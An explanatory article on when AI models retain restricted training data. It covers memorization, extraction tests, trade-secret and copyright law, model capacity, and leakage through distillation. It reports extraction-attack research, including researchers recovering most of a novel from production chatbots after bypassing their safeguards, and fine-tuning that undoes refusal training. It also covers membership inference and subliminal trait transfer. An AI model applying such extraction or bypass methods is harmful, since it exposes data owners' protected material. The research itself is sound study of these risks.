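# When Knowledge Learned from Restricted Data Stops Counting as That Data

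## What does it mean to ask whether a model still holds restricted data?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Some of the most useful examples are restricted data, meaning information that law, contract or classification forbids some people to hold, use or pass on. Restricted data can include trade secrets, licensed price feeds, medical records and intelligence reports. A developer with temporary permission to use such data can return or erase it afterwards, but the finished model retains something from it, and a second model trained on the first one's outputs may too. Lawyers, engineers and data owners disagree about when what a model retains still counts as the restricted data, partly because they are often answering different questions.

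A hypothetical battery maker lends a contractor 20,000 confidential test reports. One report contains the recipe for an additive. No report states which charging pattern prolongs battery life, but anyone who compared all 20,000 could work it out. The contractor trains a model on the reports, trains a smaller model on the first model's outputs, and then returns the reports without keeping a copy. Whether the contractor still has the recipe or the charging pattern depends first on what training does.

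### What training leaves behind

A model is a mathematical function. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates this with 2x + 5, which has the form ax + b. The form stays fixed, but changing a and b changes the output for a given input. These adjustable numbers are the weights, and a modern model has billions of them. The weights start out random. The training program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the expected one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats.

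A model with two weights is enough to show this happening with the battery reports. Suppose it predicts a cell's life, in charging cycles, as a × r + b, where r is the charging speed, and training starts with a = 0 and b = 500. The first report describes a cell that lasted 900 cycles at speed 1. The model predicts 500, which is 400 too few. A standard update subtracts from each weight a small fraction, here 0.01, of the slope of the squared error with respect to that weight. Both slopes are 2 × (500 − 900) = −800, so a rises to 8, b rises to 508, and the prediction for that cell becomes 516. The next report changes the weights again. After 20,000 reports, a might settle at a negative value, which would mean that faster charging shortens a cell's life. This value is a crude charging rule, though no report states it. The calculation never used the recipe, and two numbers couldn't store it anyway.

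A language model has far more capacity, and it predicts text. Software splits each document into tokens (words or parts of words), and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of "once upon a", after which a model trained on fairy tales will probably rank "time" first. In the same way, training on the report with the recipe makes each successive word and quantity in the recipe more probable. If training raises those probabilities enough, the right opening phrase will make the model produce the rest. This is memorization, which means that someone can reproduce a specific training text from the model's weights. Getting the text out by prompting the model is called extraction.

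The Copyright Office cites a demonstration that tested Meta's Llama 3 on Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 20 percent and each later word more than 90 percent. English grammar doesn't make "furiously" that likely, so the model had learned this particular sentence. A pattern can be as general as the shape of a fairy tale or as specific as one sentence, and ordinary training produces both. Cooper and Grimmelmann are therefore right to resist the common defence that a model contains only "statistical patterns".

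The contractor would probably take a model that another company had already trained on a vast body of general text, a stage called pre-training, and continue training it on the battery reports, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning works in the same way as pre-training but starts from the trained weights instead of random numbers. Meta published the weights of Llama 3, for example, and other companies trained them further to make new models, including Perplexity's Sonar and Nvidia's Nemotron. The Copyright Office therefore warns that a broad reference to a model's "training" can hide who trained it, on which data, and for what purpose. For the battery maker, public chemistry and confidential test results end up in the same weights, so if the fine-tuned model names an additive, the name could have come from either source.

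The contractor made its smaller model by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs or output probabilities of another (the teacher). The contractor might ask the teacher 100,000 questions about batteries and train the student on the answers. None of the reports would be in the student's training set. The student could most obviously learn the recipe from an answer that contains it, but if no question is about additives, perhaps no answer does. The student is more likely to learn the charging rule, since that rule would shape any competent answer about charging.

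### An isolated item and a spread pattern

The recipe is an isolated item that appears in one record, and the other 19,999 records give no help in guessing it. The charging rule, by contrast, is a pattern spread over many records, and it depends little on any one of them.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, draw a similar distinction between what a model holds about a particular dataset (unintended memorization) and what it holds about the process that produced the data (generalization). Their example is a training text that asks for 2 to the power of 100 and gives the 31-digit answer. A model that later produces the right digits may have stored that text, or it may be able to multiply. The output alone does not show which, and a language model can be coaxed into producing almost any string. One correct answer about the battery maker's additive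 is therefore not proof that the model still holds the battery maker's data.

This definition also weakens the contractor's position, because a contractor could report almost no memorization and still have what the battery maker most wanted to keep. How cells age under different charging patterns is a fact about the process behind the reports, so the charging rule falls mostly under generalization, which Morris and colleagues subtract before they count anything as memorized. That is sensible for their purpose of measuring how much a model can store.

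A language model can learn a rule that no document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 only on the distances and directions between known cities and places with made-up names such as "City 50337". No document identified City 50337, but the model could afterwards answer that it was Paris, that it was in France, and what people eat there. The ability was unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complicated structures. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and current models are well beyond both, so the result is better treated as proof that this can happen than as an estimate of how often it does. A model can also apply a rule without being able to state it. The two-weight model above cannot state anything, but its output would still lead the contractor to charge slowly.

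The theory is different for isolated items, which share no pattern with any others. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes a theorem that in certain settings a learning method must memorize such items to get close to the best possible accuracy. The same intuition applies to the recipe, which a model either stores or misses because there is nothing to infer it from. It is less clear how far the theorem applies beyond those settings, and the survey notes doubts about more typical datasets.

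### What makes data restricted

"Restricted" covers several legal regimes, and each protects a different thing. The same 20,000 reports can fall under all of them at once.

Trade-secret law protects valuable information that is actually secret and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, which restates the US federal definition, lists formulas, compilations, methods and processes, "whether or how stored". The recipe is a formula and the full set of reports is a compilation. The charging rule looks like a method, though the battery maker may never have worked it out.

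Copyright does not require secrecy, but it protects only original expression. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren et al., 2026) quotes the US statute, which excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation" and the like. Copyright may give the wording of the test reports some protection, but it does not protect the chemistry in the recipe or the charging rule, however much they cost to discover.

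A contract can restrict the use of knowledge that copyright leaves free, if the parties agree to it. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, describes how AI companies use this to their advantage. Their terms of service commonly forbid customers to train competing systems on a model's outputs, which bans one kind of distillation. These clauses apply even when the outputs are neither secret nor original, and they lack trade-secret law's exceptions for independent discovery and reverse engineering. *Shadow Derivatives* proposes that courts scrutinize such clauses more closely before enforcing them. That proposal is contestable when both parties are large companies with lawyers, but the essay's underlying observation holds that a contract can forbid a use without the law otherwise protecting the knowledge.

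Privacy law covers information about people. If technicians signed the test reports, their names are personal data even though the battery results are not. Classification depends on a government's decision about who may see the material, regardless of its originality or commercial value. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was preparing secure environments in which AI companies could train models on classified data. Until then, models had been allowed to process such data but not to be trained on it. Putting a document in a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, but training on it does, and every copy of the weights includes those changes.

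### What the weights contain and what the law calls them

Much of the public argument confuses a question of fact, what someone can extract from the weights, with a question of law, whether the weights are a copy, a misused secret or a breach of contract. The weights can fit none of these legal categories even though someone can extract the data, or fit one even though no one can.

A file can contain all the information in a work without legally being a copy of it. Haviv and colleagues give the example of an encrypted PDF to which nobody holds the key. It contains exactly as much information as the readable file, but is arguably not a copy under copyright law, since nobody can turn it back into the work. They conclude that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. Cooper and Grimmelmann, drawing on the same body of research, argue instead that a model that has memorized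 a text is a copy of it. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to take a position between these two and find a copy only where extraction is straightforward, though they do not much like that outcome as policy. (Lemley has represented AI developers in some of the relevant lawsuits.) The first two courts to address the issue directly, one German and one British, gave opposite answers about different models in 2025. These writers disagree mainly about what the word "copy" should cover, not how models work, so more measurement alone will not settle the question.

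There can also be a legal problem even if the model retains none of the restricted information. Commenters told the Copyright Office that developers may discard their data once training ends, and the Office replied that this does not affect the infringement analysis, because the copying has already happened. Likewise, if the battery maker lent its reports for one analysis and the agreement ruled out any other use, the contractor broke the agreement by training a model at all, even if no one could recover anything from either model. Sending the reports back meets the duty to return them, but it doesn't settle whether the training was allowed or whether the models still contain information from the reports.

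### Four tests

The rules that courts, contracts and data owners apply to this problem fall roughly into four groups. The groups and their names make the rules easier to compare, but they are not an established classification.

- A source test asks whether the developer used restricted data in making the model.
- A content test asks whether anyone can recover restricted data from the model.
- A counterfactual test asks how the model differs from one made without the restricted data.
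- A substitution test asks whether the model replaces the restricted data, or its owner's product, in use.

Working documents often mix these tests. Firms that sell financial data have long had to define when a customer's own calculations stop being the seller's data. EMMI, the Brussels institute that publishes money-market benchmark rates, requires in its *Derived Data License Agreement* (2026) that derived data bear no resemblance to the original, and that nobody be able to recreate the original from it or readily reverse-engineer it. Those are mainly content tests. TP ICAP (2023), a broker that also sells market data, has a similar condition on reverse engineering and adds a substitution test, under which the new data must not serve as a replacement for the original data or for TP ICAP as a source.

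The counterfactual idea comes from machine learning. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) defines an algorithm as having memorized an example's label if the model predicts that label when trained with the example but would be unlikely to predict it when trained without it. For the battery reports, the answer depends on how much the comparison leaves out. Without the one report that contains the recipe, the contractor's model would probably lack the recipe but have the same charging rule. Leaving out any other single report would hardly change the model. Only a comparison that leaves out most of the collection would show where the charging rule came from. A content test is harder to apply to the charging rule than to the recipe, because the rule has no original text to find, while an examiner who has the recipe knows which words and quantities to look for.

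## How much training data can be recovered from a model?

An examiner who has the battery maker's recipe can start by typing the first half of the relevant report into the contractor's model and checking whether the model produces the second half. Most measurements of memorization are versions of this test. Researchers have used them to recover entire novels from some models and almost nothing from others, and the result depends heavily on how hard the examiner tries.

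### Counting what comes out

The standard extraction test takes 100 consecutive tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50, and counts a success only if the model's continuation matches the other 50 (about 37 words) exactly. Researchers call this discoverable extraction, and they call a text that passes discoverably memorized. They usually use greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable next token, so the same prompt produces the same output every time.

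Commercial chatbots mostly draw each token at random instead, favouring the more probable ones, so the same prompt can give many different answers. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the yes-or-no result with the probability that the model produces the passage. This is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token in turn. If each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 90 percent, the whole passage has a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent.

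The yes-or-no test can miss a passage that a model is able to reproduce. In one example, the open model Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first at each of the first 36 positions but second at the next, so greedy decoding took the wrong token there and never returned to the original text. Random sampling produced the whole passage 16.2 percent of the time, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

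Someone who can keep trying may recover a passage even if each attempt is unlikely to yield it. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001, that chance is about 1 percent for ten attempts, 63 percent for 1,000, and 95 percent for 3,000. The attacker also has to recognize the right answer. That is easy with a credit card number, which anyone can check elsewhere, but someone looking for the additive recipe might have to test each candidate in a laboratory.

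A match is evidence of memorization only if the model would probably not have written the same words without training on them. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, by comparing 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data with 5,000 from entries dated after training ended. When the model had to supply only 10 tokens, it reproduced 7.54 percent of the training passages and about 1.84 percent of the later ones. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 percent and 0.04 percent. A 50-token match is therefore strong evidence of memorization, while a 10-token match is weak evidence.

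Morris and colleagues are more sceptical of extraction. They trained small models on carefully deduplicated text. Once the dataset was large enough, the models completed unseen passages almost exactly as often as training passages, so they attributed all the successful extractions to generalization. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object that this ignores the training data's near-copies of the "unseen" passages, and that a negative result from one procedure can't discredit a carefully controlled positive result from another. The second objection seems right, because the most dramatic extractions come from much larger models and from texts with many copies online, which Morris and colleagues didn't test.

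### From short passages to whole books

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that a large language model could reproduce passages of its training data word for word. Their next study found that models reproduced more training text when the models were larger, the prompts were longer, or the text was repeated more often in the training data. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT. They could not see OpenAI's training data, so they counted only outputs of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched text in a large collection OpenAI had probably used. Most research on extraction reported averages over random samples, which are little help in judging how much of a particular work can be recovered.

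Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured individual books instead. They took 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of almost 200,000, and tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They tested a 100-token passage starting every 10 characters in each book, and counted the second half as extracted if the model, when given the first half, would produce it at least once in 1,000 attempts. Most models had memorized little of most books, but there were large exceptions. The table shows what share of two novels lies within passages a model would produce at least once in 100 attempts.

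| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

All three models had trained on Books3, which contains both novels. These percentages describe separate passages, each with its own prompt from the book, which would be an impractical way to pirate a novel. But Llama 3.1 70B also generated nearly all of *Harry Potter* in one continuous run, starting from the first few words. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 means identical, and most of the differences were in formatting or American spelling. As a check, the researchers tried four books published after the model's training ended and extracted only copyright notices and popular quotations.

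Commercial systems add safeguards against reciting books, such as refusals and output filters. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such systems in August and September 2025, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8 percent of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok continued the book when asked. Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards, and GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter.

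*Harry Potter* is close to a worst case. Across the eleven copyrighted books in the study, most experiments recovered 10 percent or less. The settings differed between systems, so the four figures are not a ranking, and all four companies have since released newer models. The study does show that a commercial system with safeguards can still reproduce most of a book. Extracting the rest of *Harry Potter* cost about $2.44 with Gemini and about $120 with Claude, which is much more than the price of a retail copy.

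### Text that fine-tuning brings back

Training a chatbot to refuse requests for memorized text may leave that text in its weights. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, using only Haruki Murakami's novels as examples. They then gave the models summaries of passages by 32 other authors. The outputs included long word-for-word extracts from those authors' books, the longest more than 460 words. Murakami's novels could not have supplied this text, so it must have been in the weights already. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels had a similar effect, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories led the models to reproduce much less memorized text.

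Meta has published versions of Llama 3.1 405B from before and after chat training, so Liu and colleagues could compare the two. By their measure, the version without chat training reproduced up to 92 percent of a book. Chat training lowered the figures to between 10.5 and 24.5 percent, and fine-tuning on Murakami then raised them to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent.

These percentages are weaker evidence than the long extracts. The study's headline result is that the models reproduced up to 85–90 percent of some books, but it counts every match of five words or more and pools the matches from 100 outputs per passage. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that five words in a row are often ordinary English, and that a detailed plot summary already gives the model many of the book's words. In 24 of the 243 combinations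 of book and model, the study reported coverage of 20 to 51 percent even though no output matched more than 20 consecutive words of the passage it was meant to reproduce. GPT-4o scored 19.4 percent on *The Handmaid's Tale* even after fine-tuning on the machine-written stories.

Cooper also co-wrote the two studies of book extraction described above, and so has a rival method to defend. But the objection is consistent with Liu and colleagues' figures. For authors other than Murakami, matches of five to nine words make up 76.6 percent of the coverage, and matches of 50 words or more only 5.6 percent. Liu and colleagues reply that, based on their controls, chance would produce much less coverage than they found. Cooper accepts that the long extracts are genuine, and in a few cases they add up to most of a book. With GPT-4o, matches of more than 50 words cover 68.9 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

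Testing the finished chatbot is therefore not enough for the contractor. A customer who can fine-tune the model may be able to extract text that the chatbot would never produce.

### What makes a text stick

Models are much more likely to reproduce passages that are repeated in their training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) grouped passages by how often they appeared in the training data. A model called Comma reproduced the next 50 tokens in 0.9 percent of attempts for passages that appeared once, and in 48.5 percent for passages that appeared ten times or more. The second figure is rough because that group had only 26 passages. The effect also varies between models. For OLMo 3, the rate rose only from 0.2 to 2.8 percent.

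Famous novels have many copies online, and other pages often quote them. The battery recipe appears in one confidential report, so the results for *Harry Potter* probably exaggerate the risk that the recipe could be recovered. But developers often make several passes through a small dataset during fine-tuning, and a contractor who makes ten shows the model the recipe ten times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites research in which the number of facts a model could store grew with both its size and the number of passes through the data.

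Larger models generally memorize more, but size doesn't fully explain the differences between models. Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B are nearly the same size, yet far more of *Harry Potter* can be recovered from the newer model. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues saw the same trend across versions of Llama and point to training choices, such as whether the developer removed duplicates from the data.

Compressible text, which has a lot of predictable structure, should also be easier to memorize. Morris and colleagues measure memorization by how much shorter the description of a text becomes when the model is used to encode it. A report full of standard phrases needs little extra storage because the model can already predict most of it, while a table of unpredictable laboratory readings needs much more. But a model might also produce predictable text without having seen it, which makes memorization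 harder to prove.

### Is a model too small to hold its data?

AI developers sometimes argue that a model cannot contain its training data because it is so much smaller. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a British case about the image generator Stable Diffusion, the training data was about 220 terabytes and the model's weights were 3.44 gigabytes, a ratio of roughly 64,000 to 1. Lemley and Cooper quote a similar comparison from 2022 by Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, who described about 2 billion images going into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. Dividing 3.44 gigabytes evenly among 2 billion images gives less than two bytes per image, which is far too little to store a photograph.

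This shows that the model can't contain all of its training images, but it could still contain some of them, because training doesn't have to divide the space evenly. If 220 terabytes held 2 billion images, the average image would take up about 110 kilobytes. A thousand complete images would need about 110 megabytes, or 3 percent of the weights, and the ratio of training data to weights would still be 64,000 to 1. Researchers have extracted some training images from Stable Diffusion.

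File size is also only a rough guide to how much a model can store. Morris and colleagues measured storage directly by training small models on random strings. Random strings contain no pattern to learn, so a model that predicts them better than chance must have stored information about those particular strings. As the researchers added data, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the numerical precision of each weight doubled the space the weights took up but raised the average stored only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

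Other estimates differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test with its own family of models and measured only about 0.8 bits.

The choice of estimate matters little to whether a large model could store a single work. At 0.8 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters could store 7 gigabytes. The first *Harry Potter* book has about 77,000 words, or roughly half a megabyte of plain text, so the model could hold about 14,000 books of that length even without compression. This extrapolates a long way from small models, and a real model also uses its weights for other things, but the estimate would have to be thousands of times too high for one novel not to fit.

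Average extraction rates can hide near-complete memorization of individual books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. The average may be useful for comparing models, but Orwell's publisher needs to know how much of *1984* was memorized.

In the contractor's case, limited capacity might keep a model from storing the whole collection, but not from storing the recipe. Companies often fine-tune a model by training a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a capacity of 2 bits per parameter for an adapter on one model, and treats this as a lower bound. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million parameters could store about 2.5 megabytes. If each of the 20,000 reports has 2,000 words, the whole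 collection comes to about 240 megabytes, nearly a hundred times what the adapter could store. A 200-word recipe takes up about one kilobyte, so it would easily fit.

### What a failed extraction shows

An examiner who tries and fails to extract the recipe has not necessarily learned much about the weights, because the prompt may have been too short. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues could extract about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. But they could not extract some passages of other books with any prompt length they tried.

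The examiner may also miss memorized text by stopping too soon. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B assigned to passages from *The Da Vinci Code* with those it assigned to passages from a later book by the same author, which could not have been in its training data. They counted a passage as memorized if it was more probable than anything in the later book, excluding quotations from older texts. By this standard the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. The least probable memorized passages would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

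It is a stretch to say that anyone can "reproduce" such a passage, and Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues suggest reserving the term "extractable memorization" for text that comes out within a realistic number of attempts. A content test needs a similar limit, because otherwise a company could fail it over text that nobody will ever see.

If 3,000 independent attempts with one prompt never produce the recipe, the chance of a single attempt producing it is very likely below 0.1 percent for that prompt and those settings. Another prompt, or the same model after fine-tuning, might give a different result. A model can also retain traces of its training data when none of the text can be extracted. In some of Morris and colleagues' experiments, membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given item was in the training set, worked well on models from which they could extract no training text.

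### Facts and patterns

Verbatim copying is easy to detect. But suppose the contractor's model never repeats the report, and instead answers a question about additives by naming the right compound and roughly the right quantity. A search for matching text would find nothing, even though the information the battery maker wanted to protect has leaked. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) describes an argument from earlier work that comparing the meaning of outputs and training data can reveal leaks that comparing the words misses.

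A looser comparison also produces more false alarms. The name of a compound is only a few tokens long, and even 10-token matches were often possible without memorization. If chemists commonly use a dozen additives for the same purpose, a model that has never seen the report will sometimes name the right one. The examiner needs to know how often a comparable model trained without the battery maker's data gives the same answer. If that model names the compound in one answer out of twelve and the contractor's model names it in eleven, the data is the likely explanation. If both models name it in eleven, the answer is almost no evidence of where the contractor's model got it.

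The charging rule is harder still, because a model could also have learned similar advice from published research. A comparison model trained without most of the collection would help, but it would probably be worse at many battery questions, so the examiner would still have to work out how much of the difference came from the charging rule.

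## What passes from one model to another in distillation?

The contractor's smaller model trained only on the larger model's answers, never on the battery maker's reports. Engineers sometimes recommend distillation as a privacy measure because a student model can't memorize a document it never trained on unless the teacher passes it on. Experiments partly support this, but they also show students picking up things from a teacher that its outputs never mention.

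### Copying probabilities or copying text

In soft distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Suppose the text so far is "To make a battery last, charge it", and the teacher gives "slowly" 70 percent, "overnight" 20 percent and "quickly" 10 percent. The student starts with 40, 30 and 30 percent. The training program measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which adds up p × ln(p/q) over all tokens, where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. In this example, the divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.20. It is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so the program adjusts the student's weights to reduce it.

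Developers often flatten both sets of probabilities first by raising each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called the temperature, and rescaling the results to add up to 100 percent. At T = 2, the teacher's 70, 20 and 10 percent become about 52, 28 and 20 percent. The less likely words then count for more, so the student learns more about how the teacher ranks them.

In hard distillation, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it as it would on any other text. In the example, the student would get only the word the teacher produced, such as "slowly". Someone who can use the teacher only through a chat service that hides its probabilities has to distill this way, but the contractor has both models and can choose. In a variant called on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it, so the student never trains on text the teacher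 wrote.

### How much memorized text a student inherits

Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, trained three models on the same million web texts from the FineWeb collection. The teacher was a Pythia model with 12 billion weights. The student had 1.4 billion weights and learned by soft distillation at T = 2. A baseline of the same size trained on the texts in the ordinary way. The researchers then ran the standard 50-token extraction test on every text to find what share each model had memorized. They repeated the experiment with two other model families.

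| Model | Pythia | OLMo-2 | Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.33% | 8.90% | 3.45% |
| Baseline | 0.17% | 0.40% | 0.86% |
| Student | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.26% |

The students memorized less than the baselines and predicted new text better. The Pythia student closed about a sixth of the gap in prediction between its baseline and its teacher, and the OLMo-2 student closed almost nine-tenths.

A model of the student's size would memorize some texts without any teacher, so to find what came from the teacher, the researchers looked at the 1,955 texts that the Pythia teacher had memorized and the baseline had not. The student had memorized 18 of them, or 0.9 percent. Nearly all of the 706 texts the student memorized had also been memorized by both the teacher and the baseline, and these shared texts were unusually repetitive and predictable.

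Borkar and colleagues attribute the reduction to the training objective. Ordinary training rewards a model only for the probability it gives to the actual next word, which pushes a small model to memorize text it can't otherwise predict. Soft distillation lets the student spread its probability over several words. This can't be the whole explanation, because a teacher that has memorized a text gives nearly all the probability to the actual next word, and training a student to match that is much like training it on the text itself. The temperature probably matters too. If a teacher gives one word 99 percent and spreads the rest evenly over 100 others, a temperature of 2 lowers the 99 percent to about 50. Raising the temperature reduced memorization in the experiments.

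For hard distillation, the researchers gave the teacher the first 50 tokens of each text and trained a new student on those tokens plus the teacher's continuation. This student also memorized 0.07 percent of the texts, but it inherited 50 of the texts that the teacher had memorized and the baseline had not, about 2.7 times as many as the soft-distilled student. It inherited more because the teacher's continuation of a memorized text was the original wording, so the student trained on that wording directly.

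The soft-distilled student trained on the same million texts as its teacher, which supplied only the probabilities, and the hard-distilled student had the real opening of every text. These numbers therefore do not measure what leaks to a student with no access to the data, such as the contractor's, which has none of the reports. The 0.9 percent does show that a small model can train on the original texts and still memorize almost none of what only the larger model could hold.

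In an experiment closer to the contractor's case, Borkar and colleagues removed the 706 texts the student had memorized from its training data, kept the teacher that had trained on them, and distilled again. The new student memorized only four texts, none of them among the 706. This suggests that the teacher's probabilities on other texts did not pass the removed texts to the student, even though those texts were the easiest to memorize.

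### Translation students that memorized more

Another experiment gave the opposite result. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained teachers on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs in each of five translation directions. The teachers then retranslated all the source sentences, and smaller student models trained on those translations. The students produced exact copies of the original translations 3.4 percent more often than baseline models trained on the originals.

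That figure alone is weak evidence of memorization, because a short sentence may have only one or two good translations, and a better translator will find them more often. The second measure is stronger evidence, because it counts the cases in which a model produces the complete original translation from a source sentence with at least a quarter cut off. For example, given only the Polish for "Trinidad and Tobago national team", a student produced "Trinidad and Tobago national football team". Such cases made up a 57 percent larger share of exact matches in students than in baselines.

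The students also memorized the teachers' own wording. One student, when given a truncated phrase about the electrical industry in the Dominican Republic, added the website name "AmarillasLatinas.net", which it had learned from the teacher's translation of the full phrase. Such cases outnumbered those involving original translations, 59 percent to 41. If a teacher had paraphrased the battery recipe, a student could memorize the paraphrase, and an examiner searching for the original wording would miss it.

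The disagreement more likely comes from how much original text the teachers passed on than from the type of distillation. Dankers and Raunak used only hard distillation, but Borkar and colleagues' hard-distilled student also memorized less than its baseline. The translation teachers reproduced 18.4 percent of the original translations exactly, while the Pythia teacher reproduced 0.33 percent of its texts. The teachers' translations may also have been more regular than the originals and therefore easier to learn. Neither study tested these explanations, and the tasks are too different to compare the percentages directly. In both studies, though, the students memorized less than their teachers.

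The translation students weren't fully separated from the data either. They trained on every original source sentence, which is half of each pair.

### Students that never had the data

In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) split 11,000 examples of instructions and answers in half, trained teachers on one half, and used only the other half for distillation. They then ran membership inference on the students to see whether a student's outputs could show which examples its teacher had trained on.

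The usual score for such an attack is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen training example above a randomly chosen outside one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best attacks on the teachers scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Attacks on the three GPT-2 students averaged about 0.6, though attacks on the most exposed student in the study reached 0.83. All six distillation methods leaked some information about which examples the teacher was trained on. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of outside examples, the attacks on the GPT-2 students caught only 6 to 7 percent of the teacher's training examples.

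Zhang and colleagues also write that students memorized 11.35 percent of the samples their teachers had memorized. This figure counts samples for which the student and teacher could recite the same number of tokens, which need not be the whole passage. It is therefore not directly comparable to the much lower rate that Borkar and colleagues found.

Averages can hide individual items that remain exposed. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used a stronger attack. They trained many models with a given item and many without it, learned how the outputs differed, and looked for the same difference in a student. Distillation lowered the attack's average accuracy. But for one in twenty photographs in a collection of small images, it lowered the accuracy by less than 8 percentage points, even though the students had never trained on those photographs.

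In one case, researchers could tell with 73 percent accuracy (guessing would give 50) whether a teacher had trained on a photograph of a red parrot. They did this from predictions about ten other images, only two of which showed birds. The others had similar red tones, and training on the parrot had made the teacher slightly more likely to classify red things as birds. A student that copies the teacher's predictions also copies this tendency.

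A student without access to the data can't contain more information about it than the teacher does, because everything it learned about the data came through the teacher. *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that training examples were easier to identify from the students than from the teachers in 12 teacher–student pairs. Both can be true because the limit applies to the best possible attack, and a particular attack may still work better on the student. Higher distillation temperatures reduced verbatim memorization in Borkar and colleagues' students but made Jagielski and colleagues' attack somewhat more successful.

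Membership inference doesn't recover the battery report, since the examiner must already have it to run the test. A positive result would show only that the teacher had trained on the report, which the contractor doesn't dispute.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The parrot affected images that had little to do with parrots. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a more extreme version of this effect in language models in *Nature* in 2026 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. After removing everything except numbers, they trained a student model on the lists and asked it to name its favourite animal. The student often named the same animal as the teacher. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) repeated the experiment with a model of 7 billion weights. The student chose "cat" in 91.1 percent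 of its answers, while a control student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher chose it in 2.9 percent.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the two models starting from the same weights. Teaching a model to love cats changes its weights slightly, and because the model also uses those weights to produce numbers, the numbers change slightly too. A student that starts from the same weights can learn to match those numbers through a similar weight change, which also makes it love cats. As the theory predicts, the effect did not occur between models with different starting weights.

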